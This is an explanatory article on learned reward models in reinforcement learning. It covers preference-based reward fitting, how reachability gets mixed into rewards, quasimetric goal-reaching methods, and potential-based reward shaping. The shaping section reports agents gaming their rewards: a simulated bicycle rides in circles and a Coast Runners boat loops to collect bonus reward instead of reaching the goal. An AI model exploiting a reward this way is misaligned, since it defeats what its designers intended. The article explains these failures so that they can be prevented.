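# Conflating what is reachable with what is wanted in learned reward models

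## What separates a reward from knowledge of how the world works?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody has a formula for a well-tidied table or a helpful answer, so for tasks like these developers often train a second program, called a reward model, on human judgements and use its outputs as the rewards.

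A reward model stands in for what people want. The judgements behind it may also reflect a sense of how likely the agent is to bring about a result, and how soon. This reachability is knowledge of how the world works, and researchers disagree about whether a reward model should contain any of it. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) deliberately include such knowledge so that a robot needs fewer human judgements. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) try to keep it out so that the reward still works after the environment changes.

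### The parts of the problem

The formal setting is a Markov decision process. A state, s, is the situation at one moment, and an action, a, is what the agent does in it. The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent picks action a in state s. The reward, r(s, a), is a number for a single step.

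The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates these parts with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. How fast the room warms is part of the dynamics. The thermostat can influence the temperature by switching the heater on or off, but it cannot change the dynamics. If the owner fits a stronger heater, the dynamics change but the reward does not, because the people in the room still want the same temperature.

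Some researchers make the reward depend only on the state, r(s), and not on the action. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) justifies this choice by noting that how good an action is depends on the dynamics, so a reward for the action itself would not carry over to an environment that responds differently. For example, if a thermostat were rewarded for switching the heater on rather than for the temperature, its goal would include the assumption that the heater warms the room.

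An agent rarely cares about one step only. The return adds up the rewards over a whole course of behaviour:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The expectation is an average over every possible course of behaviour, weighted by its probability. That probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the dynamics' transition probabilities at each step, while the rewards appear only in G. A value therefore combines knowledge of the dynamics and knowledge of the rewards in a single number. For this reason, as *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) points out, a change in the dynamics of a few states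 can alter values everywhere.

The last definition is the advantage, which compares one action with the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Under the best possible policy, no action has a higher expected return than following the policy, so the advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

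### The parcel and the dock

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, with a parcel 8 steps away in one direction and a charging dock 2 steps away in the other. Its owner values fetching the parcel at 10 and docking at 4. Every other state earns 0, every move succeeds, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the episode ends when the robot reaches either goal. A goal d steps away is then worth its reward times γ^d.

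| | Parcel | Dock |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on arrival (how much the owner wants it) | 10 | 4 |
| Steps away (how reachable it is) | 8 | 2 |
| Discount for the distance | 0.9⁸ = 0.430 | 0.9² = 0.810 |
| Value of heading there | 4.30 | 3.24 |

The robot should fetch the parcel. The 10 and the 4 describe what the owner wants, so they wouldn't change if somebody moved the robot or blocked the corridor. The 8 and the 2 describe the corridor and don't depend on whether the owner cares about parcels. The values of 4.30 and 3.24 depend on both the owner's wants and the corridor.

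An engineer cannot recover the reward and the distance from a value alone. A parcel worth 10 at a distance of 8 steps has a value of 4.30, and so does a parcel worth 5.31 at a distance of 2. Given only the 4.30, the engineer cannot work out what the robot ought to do once the distances change. This is much of the reason for keeping rewards separate. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which reviews methods for inferring rewards from observed behaviour, describes a reward function as a succinct statement of preferences that remains useful when, for example, the noise in the dynamics changes. It adds that even a slight change of this kind can make a learned policy unusable.

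Reachability depends on the chance of success as well as distance. If the robot reached the parcel in only three out of four attempts and got nothing in the other, the parcel's value would fall to 3.23, slightly below the dock's, even though the owner's wants had not changed.

The discount factor, γ, is harder to classify as part of the reward or as knowledge of the world. It expresses patience, which sounds like a want, but it works by setting how quickly reward shrinks with distance. With γ at 0.8, the parcel is worth 1.68 and the dock 2.56, so the robot should recharge. In most systems, an engineer picks γ without asking the people whose preferences the reward model is supposed to capture.

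In the corridor, a first step towards the parcel is the best move, so its advantage is 0. After a first step towards the dock, the parcel is 9 steps away and worth 3.87, while the dock is 1 step away and worth 3.60, so the robot does best to turn back towards the parcel. This detour is worth 0.9 × 3.87 = 3.49, compared with 4.30 for going straight to the parcel, so the step towards the dock has an advantage of −0.82. Neither first step earns any reward, so the difference between them comes entirely from what can happen later.

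### From comparisons to a reward model

In the example, the owner announces a 10 and a 4. Real people find it hard to score behaviour consistently and easier to say which of two attempts they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based the modern method on such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. The person picked the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair.

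To turn such choices into rewards they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. Let R(A) be the sum of the rewards that the reward model assigns to the steps of clip A. Then the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If one clip ends with the robot at the parcel and the other at the dock, the gap is 10 − 4 = 6, and the formula predicts that people choose the parcel 99.8% of the time. People make mistakes however large the gap is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the prediction to about 95%. Training starts with a neural network that assigns arbitrary rewards. The loss for each comparison is −log P(the clip that the person chose), which is large when the network gave that choice a low probability.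 Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss.

The policy then learns from the reward model by ordinary reinforcement learning. In the 2017 system, three processes ran in parallel: the agent acted and improved its policy against the current reward model, the software picked pairs of clips of that behaviour and sent them to people, and the reward model was trained on their answers. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

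Later systems keep this core but vary the rest. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, an AI system that reads images as well as text, replaces the person who supplies preferences for a simulated robot arm, and training alternates between updating the reward model and the policy. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the offline version, in which the agent never acts during training. Researchers fit the reward model to comparisons of recorded behaviour, use it to label every recorded step with a reward, and run a standard algorithm on the labelled data. Chatbots are a special case because, as Lambert explains, the usual set-up treats the user's prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, with effectively no next state and no discounting. This leaves little dynamics to confuse with reward unless a task runs over several turns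 or the developer rewards separate steps.

The formula adds up the rewards in a clip without discounting them, which Christiano and colleagues interpret as assuming that the person does not mind when things happen within the clip. Distance therefore has no formal role in the comparison and is supposed to enter afterwards, when the policy learns.

The formula also depends only on differences between the clips' total rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding 2 to the reward for every step leaves every prediction the same, but it changes the robot's best behaviour. A robot that paced the corridor for ever would collect 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 20, while one that fetched the parcel would collect 16.56 and then receive no more reward. The comparisons cannot rule out such a constant. Christiano and colleagues dealt with it by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero, a convention that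 no human judgement supports or contradicts. An agent can therefore stall because of an added constant, even when its reward contains no knowledge of reachability.

The formula also does not guarantee that the result is a reward. *RENEW* (2026) uses the same Bradley–Terry comparison to teach a program the dynamics, by asking people which of two imagined sequences looks more realistic. In one of its examples, the agent teleports through a wall. A person comparing success may prefer that sequence because it reaches the goal sooner, while a person comparing realism will reject it because walls are solid. The meaning of the fitted numbers depends on which question people were answering, and no one can tell which it was from the mathematics of the fit.

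### What "encoding dynamics" can mean

Researchers use phrases such as "dynamics-aware reward" and "reward entangled with dynamics" for quite different things. Knowledge of the dynamics can be in a reward model's internal features, its training labels, or the reward it outputs.

One place to separate reward from knowledge of how the world works is in a neural network's features, the internal description of the raw input from which the network computes its answer. An ordinary reward network scores each pair of state and action on its own and then adds up the scores, so, as Metcalf and colleagues observe, nothing in it explicitly represents what an action leads to. They add a second training task, in which the network predicts its own features for the next state. This task uses every step the agent has taken, including the great majority that nobody labelled. A linear layer on top of the same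 features then learns the preferences.

Such a model may represent the corridor accurately and still output 10 at the parcel, 4 at the dock and 0 elsewhere, wherever the robot starts. Its features describe the world, but its output can still describe only what people want. The dispute is empirical and concerns whether the extra task lets a model learn people's wants from fewer labels, and whether the output still reflects only those wants when information about what comes next is so easy to extract from the features.

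**In the labels.** Suppose one clip shows a single step towards the parcel and another shows a single step towards the dock. Both steps earn zero reward, so a person who judged only what the clips contain would have to call them equal. Most people would surely pick the step towards the parcel, which requires looking ahead. If they judged by advantage, and the formula used advantages in place of rewards, they would choose that step 69% of the time, given the gap of 0.82.

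*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) analyses three accounts of what a preference reflects: the reward within the clip, the clip's regret (how far its actions fell short of the best possible ones), and the change in expected return. Only the reward within the clip can do without the dynamics, because regret and expected return both require a view of what happens afterwards. Automated labels can also contain forecasts. Lambert notes that developers sometimes label an intermediate step of a language model's reasoning by letting the model continue from there and recording the outcomes. Such a label partly measures how well that model completes the task. Deciding whether labels contain knowledge of the dynamics therefore requires evidence about what people had in mind when they answered and what the labelling procedure measured, regardless of the network's design.

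Reachability can enter a reward model through its output, when the number the agent receives as reward is a distance or a value. *On mechanisms for transfer using landmark value functions* (2019) sets the reward at −0.1 times the distance from the next state to the goal, and computes that distance from value functions the agent already has. A learned temporal distance, which estimates the number of steps between two states, could fill the same role. The agent gets guidance at every step, so it doesn't have to find the goal by luck. What people want affects the reward only through the choice of goal. Distance alone would rank the dock, which is 2 steps away, above the parcel, which is 8 steps away.

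Values carry a different risk, because they can be mistaken for rewards. Suppose an engineer uses the parcel's value of 4.30 and the dock's value of 3.24 as rewards and gives them on arrival. The learning algorithm then discounts them for distance a second time, which reduces the parcel to 1.85 and the dock to 2.62. The robot goes to the dock, even though both original figures were correct as values.

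Some rewards of this kind don't mislead the agent. Potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for the discounted change in some function of the state, doesn't change the best policy. But Fu and colleagues call the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward because it grades each action by what the best policy would do in the training environment, and they can't guarantee that it will work in another one. The dispute about outputs is therefore largely a mathematical one about which distances and values a designer can use as rewards without changing the agent's best behaviour, and how far the dynamics can shift before those rewards mislead it.

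A reward model's output can also depend on the environment's dynamics without the designer intending it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, studied what happens when people judge by regret but engineers fit the usual formula, which assumes that people judge by reward. The network then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which depends on the environment's dynamics as well as on what people want. The engineers then treat this approximation as a reward in training.

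## How does an agent learn how far away a goal is?

In the corridor example, the engineer knew that the parcel was 8 steps away and the dock 2. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to learn such distances from experience. Most research on this problem belongs to goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains one policy to reach any goal state it is given. The policy π(a | s, g) and the value function V(s, g) both take the goal g as an input.

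The reward in this setting needs no human judgement. The agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. Without discounting, its return is minus the number of steps it took, so the best possible value, V*(s, g), is minus the length of the shortest route from state s to goal g. When a robot is 8 steps from the parcel, its best possible value for that goal is −8.

An untrained agent rarely reaches a distant goal, so nearly every attempt earns −1 at every step and teaches it little. The usual remedy is hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. Zhang and Stadie (2022) explain in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* that every attempt succeeds in reaching the states it passes through. If a robot sets out for the parcel and ends up at the lift, the software can change the recorded goal to "the lift"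 and train on the attempt as a successful trip to the lift.

### Why going and returning can differ

Suppose a door leads from the corridor into a storeroom and locks behind the robot. Entering takes 1 step. Getting back means going round through the loading bay, which takes 9. No ordinary distance can describe this, because an ordinary distance is the same in both directions. A quasimetric can. It is a function d(x, y) that obeys three rules for all states x, y and z:

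- d(x, y) ≥ 0
- d(x, x) = 0
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

The last rule is the triangle inequality. Shortest-route lengths satisfy it because going from x to z through y is one option, so the shortest route from x to z cannot be longer than the shortest route through y. When each step has a reward of −1, −V* is therefore a quasimetric.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, also proved the converse, that every quasimetric is minus the optimal value function of some environment. The optimal values have this structure only when the agent has many possible goals. For a single fixed goal, they can form any pattern. Restricting a network to represent only quasimetrics therefore rules out many wrong answers while still allowing the right one.

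The same guarantee does not cover an agent that is still learning. A half-trained robot may know how to get to the lift, and how to get from the lift to the roof, yet wander when its goal is the roof. Its travel time to the roof is then longer than the two shorter trips combined, which violates the triangle inequality. This matters for standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which improve their value estimates gradually and may have to represent imperfect policies along the way.

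### Pulling states apart

Wang and colleagues avoid those stages with a method called Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning (QRL). Its training data are recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, the next state s′ and the cost of the move. The software adjusts a network d to solve this problem:

maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states,

subject to d(s, s′) ≤ cost for every recorded transition.

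They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects move apart until the shortest chain is taut, so the distance between them equals that chain's length.

The robot has moved between three neighbouring spots in the corridor, from x to y and from y to z, taking one step each time, so d(x, y) and d(y, z) can be at most 1. The triangle inequality then limits d(x, z) to 2, and maximisation pushes it up to exactly 2. If the robot also once took a 5-step detour from x to z, that recording only limits the distance to 5, so d(x, z) stays at 2. At the one-way door, the robot has recordings of going in but none of coming straight back. Only the loop through the loading bay limits the return distance, so it rises to 9.

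The network obeys the triangle inequality by construction. An encoder turns each state into a list of numbers, and a final formula that can only produce a quasimetric compares two lists. Such a formula can use terms like max(0, x − y), which gives 2 for going from 3 to 1 but 0 for going from 1 to 3. To enforce the cost limits, the software raises a penalty while the network violates them. Wang and colleagues also give less weight to distances that are already large, because otherwise pulling states apart tends to outweigh the penalty.

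Their most detailed test used MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley whose momentum and the pull of gravity make many journeys easier in one direction. They divided its positions and speeds into 160 × 160 states so that they could compute the true distances, and recorded a driver that chose its actions at random. The trained agents then had 200 steps to reach the hilltop or one of nine other states. On the nine states, where perfect knowledge of the dynamics scores 100, the results were:

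| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| QRL | 85.6 |
| Q-learning with hindsight relabelling and a quasimetric network | 85.5 |
| QRL's objective with a symmetric distance | 73.3 |
| Contrastive RL, which learns from which states follow one another | 53.8 |
| Q-learning with hindsight relabelling and an ordinary network | 22.1 |

Asymmetry clearly helps, but QRL's objective makes almost no difference to control here, since Q-learning with a quasimetric network does as well. The objective matters more on harder tasks. With a simulated Fetch robot arm, a Q-learning method with quasimetric networks was among the worst performers. QRL learned to push an object with about a fifth of the experience that contrastive RL needed.

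On a set of maze tasks where a score of 100 matches a handwritten controller, QRL averaged 142 for the benchmark's fixed goals and 163 for random goals. Contrastive RL averaged 62 and 151. QRL's lead was 80 points for fixed goals but only 12 for random goals, so judging by the fixed goals alone would exaggerate its advantage.

### What "far" means when luck is involved

Wang and colleagues derived QRL for deterministic environments, in which an action always has the same result. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) equates −V* with the length of the shortest path only when moves are deterministic, there is no discounting, and each step has a reward of −1. A real robot's actions can have different results, for example when a door sticks or an object slips.

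Suppose the robot can reach its goal by two routes. Route A is a lift that takes the robot to the goal in 2 steps half of the time and jams permanently the other half. Route B is a ramp that always gets it there in 10 steps. If arrival is worth 1, a route's value is its chance of success times γ raised to the number of steps.

| | Route A (lift) | Route B (ramp) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in successful attempts | 2 | 10 |
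| Chance of arriving | 1/2 | 1 |
| Expected steps, counting failures | infinite | 10 |
| Value at γ = 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.349 |
| Value at γ = 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.904 |

Counting steps only in successful attempts makes the lift look five times closer than the ramp. The expected number of steps makes the lift look infinitely far, no better than a route that never works. Discounted value falls between these extremes, but which route it favours depends on γ. At a γ of 0.9, an even chance of never arriving lowers the value as much as 6.6 extra steps would, so the lift scores higher. At 0.99, it lowers the value as much as 69 extra steps would, and the ramp scores much higher. The two routes tie at a γ of about 0.917. The choice of γ therefore also sets how much risk the robot accepts to save time.

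QRL's constraints give the route by lift a distance of 2. The recordings include a step into a working lift and a step from there to the goal, and each limits the distance between its two states to at most 1, however often the lift jams. The jams only add a separate limit on the distance to the jammed state. The resulting distance is the one that would apply if the robot could choose whether the lift works.

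Hindsight relabelling can cause the same mistake. Out of 100 trips by lift, about 50 reach the goal and 50 end in a jam. If the software changes every recorded goal to the place where the robot ended up, the 50 failures are relabelled as successful trips to the jammed lift, and only successes remain for the real goal. With γ at 0.99, a learner that averages over those successes values the lift at 0.98 and prefers it to the ramp, although the lift's true value is 0.49.

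Developers can reduce this optimism by leaving some goals unchanged. If the software keeps the original goal for one attempt in five, about 10 failures remain alongside the 50 successes. The estimate falls to 0.82, which is still far too high but is below the ramp's 0.904. The safe amount of relabelling depends on how random the environment is, which an engineer may not know in advance.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines a related failure in methods that train a policy to imitate recorded actions, given the outcome that followed. One of its tests is a version of Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into columns to line up four. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. The agent can win for certain by playing well to the end, or it can try to win quickly by stacking four pieces in that column, which works only if the opponent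 doesn't block. A program that imitates the quickest recorded wins will learn to stack, because its examples exclude the games in which the opponent blocked.

### Measuring distance by probability

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, replace the count of steps with a probability. Imagine stopping the clock at a random future time, with a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. Let p(g | s) be the probability that an agent starting from s is at g when the clock stops. Their successor distance is

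d(s, g) = min over policies of log [ p(g | g) / p(g | s) ]

The numerator, p(g | g), is the probability of finding the agent at g if it started there. It makes the distance from a state to itself zero, even for a state the agent cannot stay in, such as a particular point in a fast turn. If the agent can wait at the goal, p(g | g) is 1. If it also always reaches the goal from s in exactly H steps, p(g | s) is γ^H and the distance is H log(1/γ), which is proportional to the number of steps.

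In those units, the lift is 8.6 steps away at a γ of 0.9 and 71 steps away at 0.99, while the ramp is 10 steps away at both. For each γ, the distance to the goal is the smaller of the lift and ramp figures. Myers and colleagues proved that this distance obeys the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random.

The agent estimates the distance by contrastive learning. The software picks a recorded state and action, together with a later state from the same recording, and trains a network to distinguish that later state from states in other recordings. The network's score approaches the logarithm of how many times more likely the goal is after this state and action than in general. Subtracting this score from the score for starting at the goal gives the distance. The features the network uses to compute the score are a form of successor features, which summarise the states a policy is likely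 to reach.

In a simple navigation task, the data contained four kinds of path, and some goals required the agent to join parts of different paths. Agents trained with the new distance reached about 80% of random goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. In AntMaze, where a four-legged simulated robot walks through a maze, the one-step version of the method succeeded 74.5% of the time on the "large-diverse" data, compared with 51.5% for QRL. On the "medium-play" data, the rates were 78.0% and 76.5%. Myers and colleagues used only small networks in the AntMaze comparison. These mazes also don't specifically test how the method handles chance, so the results support the method as a whole better than they support that part of it.

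### The recorded route and the best route

The successor distance is defined as a minimum over policies, but contrastive learning samples future states from recordings of whatever policy collected the data. If the recorded robot wandered for 30 steps before finding a parcel 8 steps away, the distance estimated from the data will be closer to 30. In MountainCar, Wang and colleagues found that contrastive RL's learned values mostly resembled those of the random driver. Enforcing the triangle inequality helps the network join good stretches from different recordings, but it can't by itself remove the wandering within each stretch.

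Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tackle this gap in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*. Their method, Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), starts from the contrastive distance and also measures distances to and from a state–action pair, (s, a), which stands for the moment when the agent has committed itself to an action but hasn't yet seen the result. It adds two requirements:

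d(s, (s, a)) = 0

exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ × average of exp(−d(s′, g)) over the possible next states s′

Under the first equation, committing to an action adds no distance, so by the triangle inequality, a state can be no farther from the goal than its best action is. The second equation averages over the action's possible outcomes, which the agent can't choose. For the lift at a γ of 0.9, a working lift is worth 0.9 and a jammed one is worth 0. These average to 0.45, and discounting by γ gives 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, the correct value. Myers and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying these rules leads to the optimal distance if the data cover every state and action.

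The tests of TMD used OGBench, a collection of goal-reaching tasks with recorded data. Some of its mazes contain teleporters with random exits, and its "stitch" datasets contain only short journeys that the agent must combine. The table gives success rates as percentages. GCIVL is another method, which learns values without a quasimetric network.

| Task | TMD | 2024 successor distance | QRL | GCIVL |
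|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 37.3 | 29.0 | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 23.0 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Ant, teleporters, exploratory data | 49.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 32.0 |
| Point robot, teleporters, stitch | 29.3 | 15.7 | 8.6 | 44.4 |
| Robot arm, noisy data | 19.6 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 26.4 |

TMD beats the two earlier quasimetric methods in every row, with the largest margin in the ant maze with teleporters, but GCIVL does best on the point robot's random maze and the noisy robot-arm data. A distance with the right mathematical properties evidently doesn't guarantee the best behaviour, because the network still has to learn it accurately from limited data.

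Distance is especially hard to learn when the goal is far away. If each update compares a state only with the next one, information about a goal hundreds of steps away has to pass through hundreds of estimates, and errors build up. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares each state with a randomly chosen later point in the same recording. With this method, a humanoid robot in a giant maze had a success rate of 26.5%, compared with 0% when using only neighbouring steps. The method was also the only one of those tested to succeed in a still larger ant maze that takes up to 4,000 steps to cross. On a real robot arm, it made more progress than the other methods on tasks such as moving four objects in a row, although the training data showed only single moves.

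The longer jumps make the method depend partly on recorded behaviour again, because the later point is wherever the recorded agent happened to go. Zheng and colleagues therefore prove only that the new policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data, and only for an idealised version with a finite table of states. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) argues that the approach needs stronger assumptions about the values than methods that update one step at a time, and that it can perform worse when a quasimetric is a poor fit.

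Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning*, instead replace some of the recorded dynamics with the assumption that the agent can move at the same speed in every direction. Its distance from a goal must then change at a rate of exactly 1 as it moves directly towards or away from the goal. The software can check this condition at any point on a map without recorded journeys. In a giant maze with a point robot, their basic method reached 82% of goals, compared with 69% for QRL, and spent 18% of the time colliding with walls, compared with 60%. Part of the gain may come from the policy, which picked intermediate targets in their method but not in standard QRL.

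The assumption fits a point on an open floor, but it fits a walking robot less well. In the giant ant maze with stitched data, the basic method reached no goals. A version that applied the condition only to the ant's position, and left the leg movements to a separate controller, reached 47%. For moving a single cube with a robot arm, even that version reached only 12%, compared with 32% for contrastive RL. Contact with an object changes the dynamics abruptly, which a rule based on smooth travel doesn't account for.

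### Turning a distance into a reward

QRL and its successors use the learned distance as a value: the policy picks actions that bring the goal closer. The software can also pay out the distance as a reward. Bae, Park and Lee (2024) do this in *TLDR*, a method for training robots to reach many places without any human supervision. Their encoder φ gives every state a position in an abstract space, where the straight-line distance stands for the number of steps. The reward for moving from s to s′ is the resulting drop in distance to the goal:

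r = ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖

In the corridor, each step towards the parcel earns about +1 and each step away from it about −1, whereas the ordinary reward is −1 whichever way the robot moves. In Bae and colleagues' tests with a simulated ant, in the open and in a large maze, this reward worked better than both the ordinary reward with hindsight relabelling and QRL's learned values. In a kitchen task where the robot worked from camera images, it touched all six objects during training but rarely achieved the goals in evaluation. Bae and colleagues suspect that the encoder learned wrong distances from the images.

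A wrong distance does more damage here than in an encoder's internal features, because the agent now earns reward for following it. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that a straight-line distance has a systematic error, because it is the same in both directions. Suppose the robot is in the storeroom and its goal is the corridor. The recorded move through the door into the storeroom counted as 1 step, so a symmetric distance also puts the corridor 1 step away from the storeroom. But the only way out is the 9-step loop through the loading bay. If the distance ignores the lock and counts steps by the shorter way round, it rises from 1 to 5 over the first four steps of the loop, then falls to 0 over the last five.

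The robot therefore loses 1 on each of the first four steps and gains 1 on each of the next five. At a γ of 0.9, the whole trip is worth −0.75 and standing at the locked door is worth 0, so the robot should stay where it is. At 0.97, the setting Bae and colleagues use for reaching goals, the trip is worth +0.35 and the robot should set off. With the correct distance, every step of the loop would earn +1, and the robot would set off at either γ. At 0.9, the robot stalls because its reward contains a mistaken belief about what is reachable.

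Progress rewards learned from video raise a similar risk, since they reward an agent based on an estimate of how far a task has advanced. *ChronoSRL* (2026) uses temporal distance only to shape the internal features of the network that estimates values, and keeps it out of both the reward and the value. This resembles how Metcalf and colleagues put dynamics into a reward model's features. *ChronoSRL* derives the final value estimate from separate predictions of when the agent will reach the goal region and how much time it will spend there.

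### False peaks

Agents can also stall when the reward is correct. In *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, Bagatella and Martius (2023) studied robots that first explored out of curiosity for the equivalent of about two hours, then had to reach goals without further practice. In a large maze, one learned value function had a peak in a corner far from the goal. An agent that always moved to the neighbouring state with the highest value walked into the corner and stayed there.

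The correct values never have such a peak. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the value of any state before the goal is γ times the average value of the states that the best action leads to. Because γ is less than 1, at least one of those next states must have a higher value than the current one, as long as the goal is reachable. A false peak is therefore always an estimation error. In most of the four environments that Bagatella and Martius tested, the agent encountered more of these peaks in failed attempts than in successful ones.

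A planner that looks k steps ahead can escape a local peak in the learned values only if it can reach a higher value within k steps. Some peaks are too broad for any practical planner, so Bagatella and Martius discard the learned values for distant pairs of states and build long routes out of short ones, which the network estimates more reliably. Combining this method with planning raised success rates markedly in the two environments with the longest tasks. If a robot freezes in a corner, the cause may therefore be its value estimates rather than its reward, so it makes sense to check the estimates first.

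### Where the goal comes from

All these methods receive the goal from outside. During training, software usually draws it from the recorded states. TLDR has its robot practise reaching the states farthest from those it has already visited, whether or not anybody would want it there. When Zheng and colleagues tested their real robot arm, they gave it the goal as a photograph of the finished scene.

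A perfect quasimetric for the building would give the distances to the parcel, the dock and the bottom of the stairwell, but it would not show which of them the owner wants the robot to reach.

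## When can distance be added to a reward without changing the goal?

A robot rewarded only for picking up the parcel may wander for hours before it earns anything. A learned distance could be used to guide it, by adding a small reward for each step that brings it closer to the parcel. Adding such rewards is called reward shaping. It can speed up learning, but the robot may also learn to collect the small rewards and never pick up the parcel.

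In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

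Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the last one. Every move along the row earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up progress toward the goal, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so going forward and back again earns a total of 1. Without discounting or a time limit, the bicycle can repeat this until it has earned far more than the 100 at the goal.

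The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 for every backward move. Going forward and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer's change. DeepMind (2020) describes a similar fault in the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where a reward for hitting green blocks along the track made going in circles the best policy.

### A bonus that cancels itself

The repaired bicycle reward is one case of a general rule, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add this to its reward:

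F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that, for any choice of Φ, a policy is optimal with the extra term if and only if it is optimal without it. The proof consists of adding up the extra terms. Over three steps, they come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each step subtracts the potential that the step before it added, so everything in the middle cancels. If G is the original return and G′ the return with shaping, then after T steps, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes it,

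G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and potentials that stay within fixed limits, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to nothing. That leaves Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Applying the argument from any later state gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The shift is the same for every action in a state, so the best action remains the best. Klassen points out that the equation holds for any policy, not only the optimal one, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

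This proof doesn't use the dynamics or require the potential to be accurate, so an engineer can set Φ(s) to minus the distance from s to the goal even if that distance is wrong. In the storeroom example, the robot's symmetric distance put the corridor 1 step away through a locked door. With γ = 0.9, a reward equal to the drop in distance made the robot stand at the door for ever. With potential-based shaping, standing there earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 1 over an endless wait. The 9-step loop through the loading bay also totals 1, because it starts at a potential of −1 and ends at 0. The mistaken distance therefore no longer favours either choice, and any positive reward for arriving makes the loop better.

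The robot at the door still earns 0.1 per step while it stays there. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common belief that a cycle earns no shaping reward. Every step around a cycle can earn a positive reward, and the theorem only fixes the total over the whole course of behaviour.

The same arithmetic shows why shaping can't replace a goal. Without a reward for arriving, every policy scores 1, including the loop and the endless wait.

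A potential can change how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its initial Q-values. The potential therefore works as a first guess about value that the agent corrects with experience, so it speeds up learning if the guess is good and slows it down if not.

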